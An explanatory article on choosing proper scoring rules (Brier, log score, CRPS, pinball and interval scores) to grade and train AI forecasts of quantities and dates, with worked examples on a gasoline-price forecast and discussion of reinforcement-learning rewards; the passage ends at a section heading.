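# Choosing a scoring rule to train and grade AI forecasts of quantities and dates

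## How a forecast of a number is stated and scored

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probabilistic forecast and the eventual outcome and returns one number. Scoring rules come from meteorology, where forecasters wanted a summary of how well their probabilities had done. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest, in 1950. Economists later used such rules to elicit people's beliefs, and statisticians used them to fit models. AI developers now use them to grade a model's forecasts, and use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give those that scored well.

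A forecast for a yes/no question is a single probability, but a forecast of a price, count or date is a probability distribution over possible values. There are several defensible ways to score that distribution against the actual value. Anyone who builds such a forecaster has to choose one, and the best choice for grading may not be the best for training.

In spring 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI bots and for people, asked what the US average price of regular gasoline would be for April 2026. The answer was $4.103 a gallon. Suppose a bot had forecast a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of $4.00 and a standard deviation of 10 cents. That forecast is decent but a little low, and each rule below gives it a different score.

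### Writing the forecast down

The bot's predictive distribution, meaning its probabilities for every value the price could take, can take several forms on the page.

- A density, f(x), is the height of the curve at each price, and area under the curve is probability. At $4.103 the height is 2.35 per dollar, so a slot one cent wide around that price holds about 2.3% of the probability.
- A cumulative distribution, F(x), is the probability that the price is at most x. Here F(4.10) is 0.84.
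- Quantiles run the other way, from a probability to a price. The 5% quantile is $3.836, the median is $4.00 and the 95% quantile is $4.164.
- A single range usually joins two quantiles. The central 90% range runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, so from about $3.84 to $4.16.
- A set of samples is a handful of prices drawn from the distribution, say $3.87, $3.95, $4.00, $4.05 and $4.13.

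Practical constraints usually determine the form of a forecast. Teams that forecast COVID-19 deaths for a shared US hub reported 23 quantiles each time. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the hub used quantiles because counts varied so much between places and weeks that a sensible common set of bins may not have been feasible. Weather centres run a simulation several times from different starting conditions and treat the runs as samples. According to its maker, the bot that won the Metaculus tournament builds a cumulative distribution from percentiles. The form matters for scoring because some rules need information that some forms leave out.

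### Calibration and sharpness

A good predictive distribution is calibrated and sharp. Forecasts are calibrated if things happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Over many forecasts, about 90% of outcomes should fall inside the 90% ranges, and the share that actually does is called the coverage. Sharpness is how narrow the distributions or ranges are, and it depends only on the forecasts. A single outcome provides almost no evidence about calibration. The gasoline price landed inside the bot's 90% range but outside its 50% range ($3.93 to $4.07), which happens to a perfectly calibrated forecaster 40% of the time.

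A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being sharp. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number μ, representing the current state of the weather, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and stated that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always stated the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2.

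The usual check on calibration is to record F(y), the forecaster's cumulative probability at the outcome y, and see whether these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. (For the gasoline forecast the value is 0.85.) Both forecasters passed. Two others, whose forecasts had deliberate errors built in, more or less passed too, including one that was wrong in every round but in offsetting ways. The check is not much use for ranking, because it cannot separate a perfect forecaster from one who ignores the weather. Gneiting and his co-authors recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, and a good scoring rule takes account of both at once.

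### Why the obvious rule fails

The most obvious scoring rule, which gives a forecaster points equal to the probability it put on what happened, can reward forecasters for misstating their probabilities. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* demonstrates this with the question "will this fair die show a six?" The true probability is one in six, about 17%. A forecaster who says 17% earns 0.83 points if any other face comes up and 0.17 if a six does, for an average of 0.72. A forecaster who says 5% averages 0.80. In general, a report of p earns 5/6 − (2/3)p on average, so the best report is zero, and a forecaster trained on this rule would learn to give a six zero probability.

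The same failure occurs with forecasts of quantities. Suppose the score is the height of the forecast density at the outcome, and the bot's bell curve around $4.00 is its true belief. Reporting that curve scores 2.82 on average. If the bot instead spreads all its probability evenly between $3.99 and $4.01, the outcome will land in that range only 8% of the time, but the density there is 50 per dollar, so the average score rises to 3.98. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard review of the subject, uses an example of this kind to show that the rule encourages forecasters to overstate the peak of their true distribution.

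A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. From here on every score is a loss, so lower is better. (Gneiting and Raftery, like Metaculus, use the opposite sign, and the literature has never settled on one.) Write S(P, y) for the loss when the forecast is P and the outcome is y, and S(P, Q) for its average when the outcome really follows the distribution Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

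so that a forecaster who believes Q can do no better, by its own lights, than to report Q. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse.

The Brier score is the easiest case to prove. For a yes/no question it is

Brier(p, y) = (p − y)²,

the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. With probability q the event happens and the loss is (1 − p)². Otherwise the loss is p². The expected loss is

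q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot reduce the last term, q(1 − q), because it does not depend on the report p. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the honest report, p = q, is the only one that minimizes the expected loss. On the die, reports of 5%, 17% and 30% have expected Brier losses of 0.153, 0.139 and 0.157.

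To apply the Brier score to the gasoline price, somebody has to turn it into a yes/no question, such as "Will the price be above $4.10?" The bot's distribution gives this a probability of 0.16. The price was $4.103, so the answer was yes and the loss is (0.16 − 1)², or about 0.71. If the threshold had been one cent higher, at $4.11, the same forecast and the same price would have given an answer of no and a loss of 0.02.

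### The log score

The log score works on the density directly:

LogS(f, y) = −ln f(y).

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the density the forecast gave to the actual value. If the possible outcomes are discrete, the score uses the probability of the actual outcome instead of the density. The gasoline forecast has a density of 2.35 at $4.103, so its score is −ln 2.35, or −0.85.

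A negative loss is harmless. Log loss is never negative on a yes/no question, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but it is negative whenever a density exceeds 1. A density is probability per unit, so a forecast that puts nearly all its probability within a span of 40 cents has an average density of about 2.5 per dollar over that span. If the bot had worked in cents, the density would have been 0.0235 and the loss 3.75. Losses are therefore comparable only between forecasts of the same quantity in the same units.

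The log score is strictly proper because a forecaster who believes g but reports f expects an extra loss equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero only when they match. It is also local, meaning that the loss depends only on the density at $4.103, so placing probability nearby at $4.09 does not reduce the loss. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by the statistician José Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, every proper local rule is the log score up to a change of scale and an added term that the forecaster cannot influence.

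The logarithmic score needs a density, which makes it awkward to use with forecasts stated as quantiles or samples. Quantiles alone do not determine a density, and they give no information about its shape beyond the outermost quantiles. With samples, an analyst must first smooth the points into a density. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, warn that the score may depend heavily on the amount of smoothing when the outcome falls in the tails.

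### The CRPS

The trouble with the Brier score on a price was the arbitrary threshold. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, gets rid of it by using all of them:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each price x, ask "is the value at most x?", take the Brier score of the forecaster's answer, and add these up over every x. Graphically, the outcome is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at $4.103, the forecast is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 more gradually, and the CRPS adds up the squared gap between them.

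Properness comes almost free. The Brier proof holds at each threshold, so a forecaster who believes G and reports F has an expected loss of

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx,

and again only the first integral depends on the report. The rule is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ there is a closed formula. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal,

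CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

The gasoline price was 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the bracketed term in the formula is 0.623. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of 10 cents gives a CRPS of $0.062. The score is in dollars, like the price, which is one advantage of the rule.

A second way of writing the CRPS explains what those 6.2 cents are:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

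where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and E means the average. A random draw from the bot's distribution misses the true price by 11.9 cents on average. Two random draws differ from each other by 11.3 cents on average, and half of that, 5.6 cents, comes off the loss. The subtraction is an allowance for uncertainty that the forecaster declared. A forecaster who says "$4.00" and nothing more gets no allowance, and its CRPS is simply its absolute error of 10.3 cents.

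This version also makes the CRPS easy to compute from samples, with no smoothing. The five prices listed earlier differ from $4.103 by 11.4 cents on average. Half the average gap between prices, over all pairings including each price with itself, is 5.0 cents. Subtracting this from 11.4 cents gives a CRPS of 6.4 cents, which is close to the exact value given such a small sample.

When the forecaster fills in ordered bins, the integral becomes a sum, the ranked probability score:

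RPS = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (Fₖ − 1{y ≤ k})², summed over k = 1, …, B − 1,

where B is the number of bins, Fₖ is the total probability in bins 1 to k, and y is here the number of the bin that came true. Some versions leave out the division. Cut the gasoline forecast at $3.90, $4.00, $4.10 and $4.20 and the five bins hold 16%, 34%, 34%, 14% and 2%. The price fell in the 14% bin, between $4.10 and $4.20, and the score is 0.25. Now swap the probabilities of the lowest bin and the middle one, which moves 18% of the probability from just below the truth to well below it. The log score stays at 2.00, because the winning bin still has 14%. A Brier score that treats the bins as unordered categories does not change either. The ranked probability score rises to 0.32.

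*GPU Forecasters* (2026) compares both rules in a training experiment. The model predicts how much faster a graphics-chip program will run after it is rewritten, giving probabilities over eight ordered bins. One version of the reward includes a Brier score that treats the bins as separate classes. Another includes the discrete CRPS, which penalizes near misses less than distant ones.

### Scores for quantiles and ranges

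A forecaster who states only a few quantiles needs a rule that works on those alone. For one quantile, the pinball loss is

PL(q, y) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q,

where q is the stated value of the τ quantile. It charges for distance, but at different rates above and below. For the 95% quantile, each dollar by which the outcome exceeds the stated value costs 95 cents, and each dollar by which it falls short costs 5 cents.

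These rates give a forecaster the lowest expected loss when it reports the τ quantile it actually believes. Raising q slightly increases the loss at the rate 1 − τ if the outcome is below q and reduces it at the rate τ if the outcome is above. In expectation, the two effects balance exactly when the probability of landing below q is τ, which is the definition of the τ quantile. At τ = 0.5 the rates are equal and the pinball loss is half the absolute error, or 5.2 cents for the gasoline median. The bot's loss is 1.3 cents for its 5% quantile and 0.3 cents for its 95% quantile.

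The interval score, which some authors call the Winkler score, grades a range from l to u that is supposed to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α:

IS(l, u, y) = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u.

The interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty proportional to how far outside the range the outcome fell. The penalty multiplier is 2/α, and α is 0.1 for a 90% range, so each cent outside adds 20 cents to the score. The gasoline price fell inside the bot's 90% range, so that range scores its width, $0.33. The price fell 3.6 cents above the 50% range, where the multiplier is 4. That range scores 13.5 cents of width plus 14.2 cents of penalty, or $0.28.

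The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the range, multiplied by 2/α. For the 90% range, that is 20 times 1.645 cents, or 32.9 cents. This relationship makes the score proper, but it is not strictly proper for a whole distribution, because two distributions with the same 5% and 95% quantiles get the same score even if they differ in between.

A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows why penalising forecasts by distance works better than counting hits. They generated a series whose spread changed from step to step, and made 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods for setting a 95% range. The first used the true quantiles at each step, and the second used the same long-run range every time. The third, taken from earlier work, minimised the average width while keeping the coverage right, by shrinking the range to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest.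 All three covered 95% of outcomes to within a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone judging by coverage and width would have picked the width-minimising method, because its average width was 3.79, against 4.00 for the true quantiles and 5.45 for the fixed range. The interval score ranked the true quantiles first at 9.55, the width-minimising method second at 10.64 and the fixed range last at 16.09.

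With several ranges and a median m, the weighted interval score averages them:

WIS = [ ½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ ] / (K + ½), summed over the K ranges.

The weights αₖ/2 cancel most of the steep multipliers, so the weighted interval score is the average of twice the pinball loss over all the stated quantiles. Averaged over every quantile level from 0 to 1, twice the pinball loss is exactly the CRPS, so Bracher and colleagues can treat the weighted interval score as an approximation to it. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial portfolios, describes the interval score as a sample at two of the levels over which the CRPS aggregates.

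The accuracy of the approximation depends on which quantiles are used. For the gasoline forecast, whose CRPS is $0.062, the median with the 50% and 90% ranges gives $0.055. The COVID-19 hub's 23 quantiles also give $0.055, because they include extra quantiles far out in the tails, where the loss for this outcome is small, and these lower the average. All 99 percentiles give $0.063.

The weighted interval score also splits into a width, a penalty for forecasting too high, and a penalty for forecasting too low, each of which a person can interpret. Bracher and colleagues split the scores this way for one-week-ahead forecasts of the 2016/17 US flu season by two models, KCDE and SARIMA. The widths were similar, but SARIMA's penalties were larger, so its average score was worse, at 0.35 percentage points against 0.25 for KCDE. Coverage alone would have favored SARIMA, because its 80% ranges contained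 88% of outcomes while KCDE's contained all of them.

### The same outcome under every rule

The table compares the losses for the bot's forecast with those for two other forecasts, one more confident and one less confident. All three have a mean of $4.00, and the outcome is $4.103 in each case.

| Loss | Std. dev. 5 cents | Std. dev. 10 cents | Std. dev. 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.56 |
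| Brier score, "above $4.10?" | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| CRPS | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Interval score, 90% range | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Weighted interval score (median, 50%, 90%) | 0.067 | 0.055 | 0.061 |

The rules here are all proper, but they rank the forecasts differently. The Brier score at this one threshold ranks the vaguest forecast first, because it happened to put the most probability above $4.10. The others all rank the 10-cent forecast first, but the interval score puts the vaguest forecast last, while the log score and the CRPS put the overconfident one last. One outcome proves little, and more outcomes would not necessarily settle the ranking. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules all rank the true distribution as the best possible forecast but can still rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. Real forecasters are all imperfect, so requiring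 a proper rule narrows the options but still leaves a choice between them.

### From a score to a reward

A statistician fits an ordinary statistical model with a scoring rule by looking for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on past data. A language model usually states its forecast in text after written reasoning, and developers commonly train it by scoring finished answers and reinforcing the good ones.

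Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a model this way on yes/no questions about news events. The model gets a question whose answer is already known, along with only the information available before the answer was. It writes eight separate answers, each with its own reasoning and final probability. Each answer is a rollout. The scoring rule grades every rollout against the real outcome, with the sign flipped so that higher is better. The training program then computes each rollout's advantage, its reward minus the average reward of its group:

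Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_K)/K,

where K is the number of rollouts. An update to the model's parameters makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, reasoning included. Then comes the next batch of questions.

The method is a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Older methods of the same family train a second network to estimate the expected reward on each question, while GRPO uses the group average. *SVoT* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning, describes the standard form, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues omit this division because it interferes with the scoring rule. The standard form also limits how far one update can move the model by capping the credit for changing the probability of any single token (a word or piece of a word).

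Suppose the three gasoline forecasts in the table were three rollouts in one group. From narrowest to widest, their advantages under the log score are −0.50, +0.40 and +0.10. The update pushes the model away from the overconfident answer, towards the 10-cent one, and slightly towards the vague one. Under the 90% interval score the advantages are −0.06, +0.19 and −0.14, so the update makes the vague answer less likely instead of more likely.

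In practice, rewards often include other terms besides the score. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a forecasting agent mainly on the negative Brier score but adds a penalty for badly formatted output. The penalty is zero for any valid answer, so it does not change which forecast is best. *GPU Forecasters* combines a Brier or CRPS term with a point for getting the exact bin right.

The advantage measures a forecast only relative to its group. If all eight forecasts in a group are identical, each has an advantage of zero, whether they are excellent or terrible, and the model learns nothing from that question.

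## What the mathematics says about tails, width and units

Proper scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize forecasts that are slightly off, too narrow, too wide or far from a surprising outcome. These penalties determine which forecaster wins a comparison and how training changes a model.

### Near misses

Suppose a rival to the gasoline bot's forecast had spread its probability evenly between $4.11 and $4.15. The actual price was $4.103, where the rival's density was zero. Its log loss is therefore infinite, because the log score is local, meaning it depends only on the density at the actual price. Yet its CRPS is 2.0 cents, better than the bot's 6.2 cents. The bot gave the actual price a reasonable density, but its CRPS is worse because it also put a lot of probability on prices well below that.

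Both verdicts are reasonable because people use forecasts for different purposes. Someone budgeting for fuel would rather have had the rival's forecast, but someone who had sold a contract that paid out below $4.11 would not.

### Two ways of adding up the CRPS

The CRPS rewards nearness to the outcome because it adds up Brier scores over thresholds. For the gasoline forecast, this can be checked by hand. Scoring the question "Is the price at most x?" at every whole cent gives Brier losses that add up to about 6.4. Each loss covers one cent of the price axis, so the total is in cents. A finer grid brings it down to the exact CRPS of 6.2 cents.

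It is equally a sum of pinball losses over quantiles. To see this, split the integral at the outcome y:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ F(x)² dx over x < y, plus ∫ (1 − F(x))² dx over x > y.

Now F(x)² is the integral of 2τ for τ running from 0 to F(x). For any level τ, the thresholds below y where F(x) exceeds τ are those between the τ quantile, q(τ), and y. They form a stretch of length y − q(τ), or nothing if the quantile lies above y. Adding up by level instead of by threshold therefore turns the first integral into the sum of 2τ(y − q(τ)) over all quantiles below the outcome, which is twice their pinball loss. The same step on the second integral gives 2(1 − τ)(q(τ) − y) for the quantiles above. Together,

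CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ PL(q(τ), y) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

The loss at each threshold is at most 1, so the penalty for a miss can never exceed the size of the miss. The tails also contribute very little to the score. When a normal forecast is correct, the quantiles below 5% and above 95% make up a tenth of all the levels but supply only 2% of the expected CRPS.

### A surprising outcome

Suppose the forecast is a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and consider outcomes further and further out.

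| Outcome | Log score | CRPS | 90% interval score | Brier score, "above 2?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 30 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 5.4 | 90 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.4 | 170 | 0.96 |

For a standard normal forecast, the log loss is 0.92 plus half the square of the outcome. The CRPS quickly approaches the outcome's distance from zero minus 0.56. The interval score for a 90% interval also grows linearly once the outcome falls outside the interval, but by 20 per unit, because of its 2/α multiplier. The Brier score for a single threshold at 2 cannot exceed 1 and is the same for every outcome above 2.

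The square in the log column comes from the normal curve, whose density falls off extremely fast. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) points out that the log loss grows linearly too for a Laplace forecast, which has thicker tails. When the standard deviation is 1 and the outcome is 10 units from the center of the forecast, the log loss is 14.5 for a Laplace forecast and 50.9 for a normal one.

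A forecaster can also limit its log loss on extreme outcomes by moving 1% of its probability into a second normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. This raises the log loss by about 0.01 when the outcome is typical, and cuts it from 50.9 to 8.3 when the outcome is 10. The CRPS for an outcome of 10 barely changes, from 9.44 to 9.38. The log score therefore gives a strong incentive to keep thick tails, while the CRPS gives almost none. Bracher and colleagues accept that the CRPS may look lenient for this reason, and think it depends on the application whether a forecast that missed completely deserves an extreme penalty.

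When a scoring rule punishes misses severely, one bad miss can outweigh everything else. In an example of Bolin and Wallin's, two models each forecast two quantities. On the first, both are centred on the truth, but model 1 is ten times as sharp. On the second, both miss by about five standard deviations, and model 2 misses by slightly less. Model 2 has the lower average log loss, 6.38 to 6.42, because its small advantage on the second quantity outweighs its large disadvantage on the first. It also has the lower CRPS, 1.97 to 2.02, so a penalty that grows linearly doesn't always prevent this.

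### The wrong width

The expected extra loss from misreporting is the squared distance between the forecast's and the truth's cumulative curves under the CRPS, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence under the log score. The divergence,

∫ g(x) ln( g(x)/f(x) ) dx for a true density g and a forecast density f,

explodes when the forecast puts very little density where outcomes actually fall. For a true distribution that is standard normal, and forecasts with the right mean and the wrong standard deviation, the extra losses are:

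| Stated std. dev. | Log score | CRPS | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a bare point) | infinite | 0.234 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.046 | 2.1 |
| 1 (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.092 | 2.5 |

Halving the true width worsens the log score two and a half times as much as doubling it. Doubling the width worsens the CRPS exactly twice as much as halving it, and the 90% interval score penalizes the two errors about equally. A single-point forecast gets an infinitely bad log score. Its CRPS is 0.798 on average, which is 41% worse than the 0.564 for the true distribution and no worse than the CRPS of a forecast with 2.8 times the true width.

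Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that the factor of two holds for any distribution that one can stretch or shrink, not just the normal. The squared distance between two cumulative curves is the same whichever of them is the forecast, and stretching both distributions by a factor of two doubles it. So forecasting a width of 2 when the true width is 1 incurs the same penalty as forecasting 1 when the true width is 2, which is twice the penalty for forecasting 0.5 when the true width is 1.

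No such general result holds for the log score. It penalises forecasts that are too narrow more than those that are too wide for the normal, exponential, Laplace and several other families, but it does the reverse for the inverse gamma family and penalises both errors equally for the Cauchy.

The comparison also depends on measuring errors in the stated standard deviation as ratios. If the true standard deviation is 1, the CRPS penalises a stated value of 0.5 by 0.046 and one of 1.5 by 0.028, so it penalises the narrow forecast more when the two errors are equal in absolute size. The claim that the CRPS favours overconfidence holds when halving the standard deviation is compared with doubling it, but does not generalise much further.

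When a model learns imperfectly, the scoring rule affects where its calibration fails. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.5 on half the questions and 2 on the other half, the model cannot tell which is which, and it can state only normal distributions centred on zero. (If it could state the mixture of the two, every proper rule would reward that.) The best single width is then 1.46 under the log score and 1.15 under the CRPS. After training on the log score, the model's 90% ranges would contain 88% of outcomes and its 50% ranges 66%. After training on the CRPS, the figures would be 83% and 59%. Under the 90% interval score, the best width is 1.56, and the figures would be 90% and 68%. No width in this family is calibrated everywhere. Of the three rules, the CRPS gives the best calibration in the middle of the distribution and the worst at the edges.

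Buchweitz and colleagues prove a related result about a forecaster who knows the spread in past data and suspects that it will shift up or down by an unknown factor. Even under a proper rule, this forecaster can generally lower its expected loss by stating a different distribution from the one it learned.

They find the asymmetry in real forecasts too. They ranked ten leading teams from the US COVID-19 hub under both rules. On average, the four teams with the widest forecasts placed two positions higher under the log score than under the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest placed 1.75 positions lower. Retail sales forecasts from the M5 competition showed a similar pattern. These teams had submitted quantiles, which the researchers had to convert into densities to compute a log score, so part of the difference in rankings may come from the conversion.

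Their test on 30 climate models is cleaner because it changes only the width. Where a model's temperature distributions were too wide, replacing each with one too narrow by the same factor lowered the model's average CRPS penalty. Where they were too narrow, replacing each with one too wide by the same factor lowered its average log penalty. Both results held for all 30 models.

### Units and scale

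Switching from dollars to cents multiplies the CRPS by 100, but it adds ln 100, about 4.6, to every forecaster's log loss, so the gap between any two forecasters stays the same. Any other strictly increasing transformation, such as taking logarithms or square roots, also preserves the gap in log loss, because it changes every forecaster's density at the outcome by the same factor. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) observe in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that users of the log score don't have to choose a scale.

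The CRPS depends on the units of the quantity being forecast. A correct normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, so losses scale with the uncertainty of the quantity. The expected CRPS is 0.056 for a gasoline price in dollars with a standard deviation of 10 cents, and 564 for a death count with a standard deviation of 1,000. In a plain average of the two, the gasoline question has one ten-thousandth of the weight of the death-count question. It has roughly that weight in training too, unless the training program rescales the advantages.

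When volatility changes over time, the CRPS can be worse than the log score at finding the better model, because its average depends mostly on the volatile stretches. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 such series and checked how often each rule gave the correct model a better score than one with the wrong noise level. The log score did so considerably more often than the CRPS.

This weighting is sometimes desirable. Bracher and colleagues argued that it directs attention to the places and weeks that matter most for public health. Bolin and Wallin make a similar point about disease counts by county, where weighting counties equally would give a person in a small county more weight than a person in a large one. But for a mixed set of questions about prices, votes and rainfall, the weights depend on the units each question happened to be written in.

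One remedy is to take the logarithm of the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS, which then measures roughly relative error. If the true count is 100, a single-number forecast of 50 has a loss of 50 on the natural scale, and a forecast of 200 has a loss of 100. On the log scale, both have a loss of 0.69. Bosse and colleagues tried this on case and death forecasts from seven models in the European COVID-19 hub. The models' ranking on individual forecasts stayed mostly the same, but their ranking by average score changed considerably. The log scale penalized models more for missing the start of a wave and less for overshooting its peak. The hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales.

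Zero has no logarithm, and the usual fix is to add a small constant to every value. Bosse and colleagues added 1. When they tried 0.001, the smallest locations got the largest weight. A very large constant brings back the original weighting. Negative values are harder to handle. Bosse and colleagues dropped the negative counts, which were reporting errors, but a forecaster of profits or temperature changes must keep them, because they are real values.

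Taking the logarithm after computing the CRPS gives an improper rule. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models did best under a score of this kind.

Scaling by a baseline is the other common remedy. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes dividing a model's CRPS by the mean absolute error of a benchmark model, which cancels the units. Dividing by population or by last month's value is harmless because the number is fixed before the forecast. Dividing each loss by the baseline's loss on the same question makes the score improper, because the divisor depends on the outcome and a forecaster gains by shifting probability towards outcomes where the baseline does well. Bolin and Wallin treat this as a defect of such "skill scores". Bosse and colleagues concede the point but say that practitioners regard the scores as largely unproblematic. That seems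 reasonable for a ratio of two averages over many questions, where one outcome hardly moves the denominator, but much less so for a reward computed one question at a time.

Bolin and Wallin's own proposal, the scaled CRPS, divides by the forecast's own spread and adds a charge for that spread:

SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The scaled CRPS is proper, can be computed from samples and gives large and small quantities equal weight. With a standard normal truth, halving the forecast's width worsens the expected score by 0.23 and doubling it by 0.14. The log score also penalizes halving more, whereas the ordinary CRPS penalizes doubling more. Bosse and colleagues object that the scaled score has no simple interpretation. The log interval score in QuantSightBench, a benchmark for language models, applies a comparable idea to stated ranges.

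### Extremes

Testing a forecaster only on the occasions when a rare, large outcome happened is biased against even a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Many users care most about such outcomes, so this is the obvious test to run. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then checks whether its forecast had predicted the rush.

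Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) used a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* to show how badly scoring can go wrong. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a signal, then an outcome scattered around it. A perfect forecaster knew the signal and stated the right distribution. An unconditional forecaster always stated the long-run distribution of outcomes. An "extremist" knew the signal but deliberately added 2.5 to it, or 2.5 times the long-run standard deviation.

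| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores best on the top 5% of outcomes, and this holds for the log score too. Multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome is equivalent to drawing outcomes from a density proportional to w(y)g(y), so the best report becomes that density instead of g. Testing only on large outcomes sets w to 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it. A benchmark built from events that made the news would have a milder version of the same fault, because someone chose the questions after seeing the outcomes.

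The proper alternative, which Lerch and colleagues credit to Gneiting and Ranjan, puts the weight on the thresholds instead of the outcomes:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Every outcome now counts, so a forecaster that overstates the chance of extremes scores worse when outcomes are ordinary. The last column of the table uses the same cut-off as the middle one, and the extremist returns to last place. But the score barely separates the perfect forecaster, at 0.018, from the one that ignored the signal, at 0.019. The log score has weighted versions that stay proper, though they are more awkward. The CRPS's scale problem recurs in the tails, and *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) develops alternatives for that setting.

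Weighting may not help. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal forecast with a thicker-tailed one. For cut-offs far out in the tail, the plain log score detected the difference much more often than the weighted scores did.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that under any proper score, however it is weighted, two forecasts can have almost equal expected losses and completely different tails. They mix a small share of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. The mixture has the heavy tail however small that share is, but its expected loss approaches the minimum as the share shrinks.

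A good average score doesn't show that a model's one-in-a-thousand estimates are reliable. Suppose the true distribution is a standard normal, and a forecast puts 99.9% of its probability on that distribution and 0.1% on a normal with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The forecast overstates the chance of an outcome above 5 by a factor of about 1,000. Yet its expected CRPS is worse than the true distribution's by only about two millionths, and its expected log loss by at most 0.001. An outcome above 5 would be informative, but even if the flawed forecast were correct, one would occur only about once in 3,200 questions.

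### For and against local rules

The best statistical argument for the log score is that the difference between two forecasters' total log losses is a log likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test for telling two candidate distributions apart when one of them is true. Lerch and colleagues use this to explain why the plain log score did so well in their comparison. In practice neither forecaster has the true distribution, but the result is robust to small departures from it.

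Defenders also argue that a forecaster should be judged only on what it said about the outcome that occurred, and that the threat of an infinite loss makes people think carefully about every possibility. Opponents reply that the threat makes people attach arbitrary tiny probabilities to everything. Buchweitz and colleagues report both views without choosing between them. For a language model, the opponents' argument seems stronger, because a single infinite or enormous loss would dominate a training batch, and any cap on the loss changes the scoring rule.

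The argument for rewarding probability placed near the outcome is that people use forecasts to make decisions. A buyer deciding whether to lock in a price at $4.20 needs the probability that the price will exceed $4.20, not the exact height of the density at $4.103. Buchweitz and colleagues note that scoring rules derived from decision problems are often non-local, and *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) suggests that scoring the whole distribution may be more appropriate when forecasts inform decisions. A local rule also depends on fine detail in the density, such as narrow spikes, that few forecasters can justify. Metaculus nevertheless grades numeric forecasts with a local rule.

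The decision argument seems stronger for forecasts used in ordinary decisions about amounts. But if the forecasts go into a risk model, where extreme outcomes cause the damage, the CRPS's insensitivity to the tails is a serious fault.

### What analysis alone cannot show

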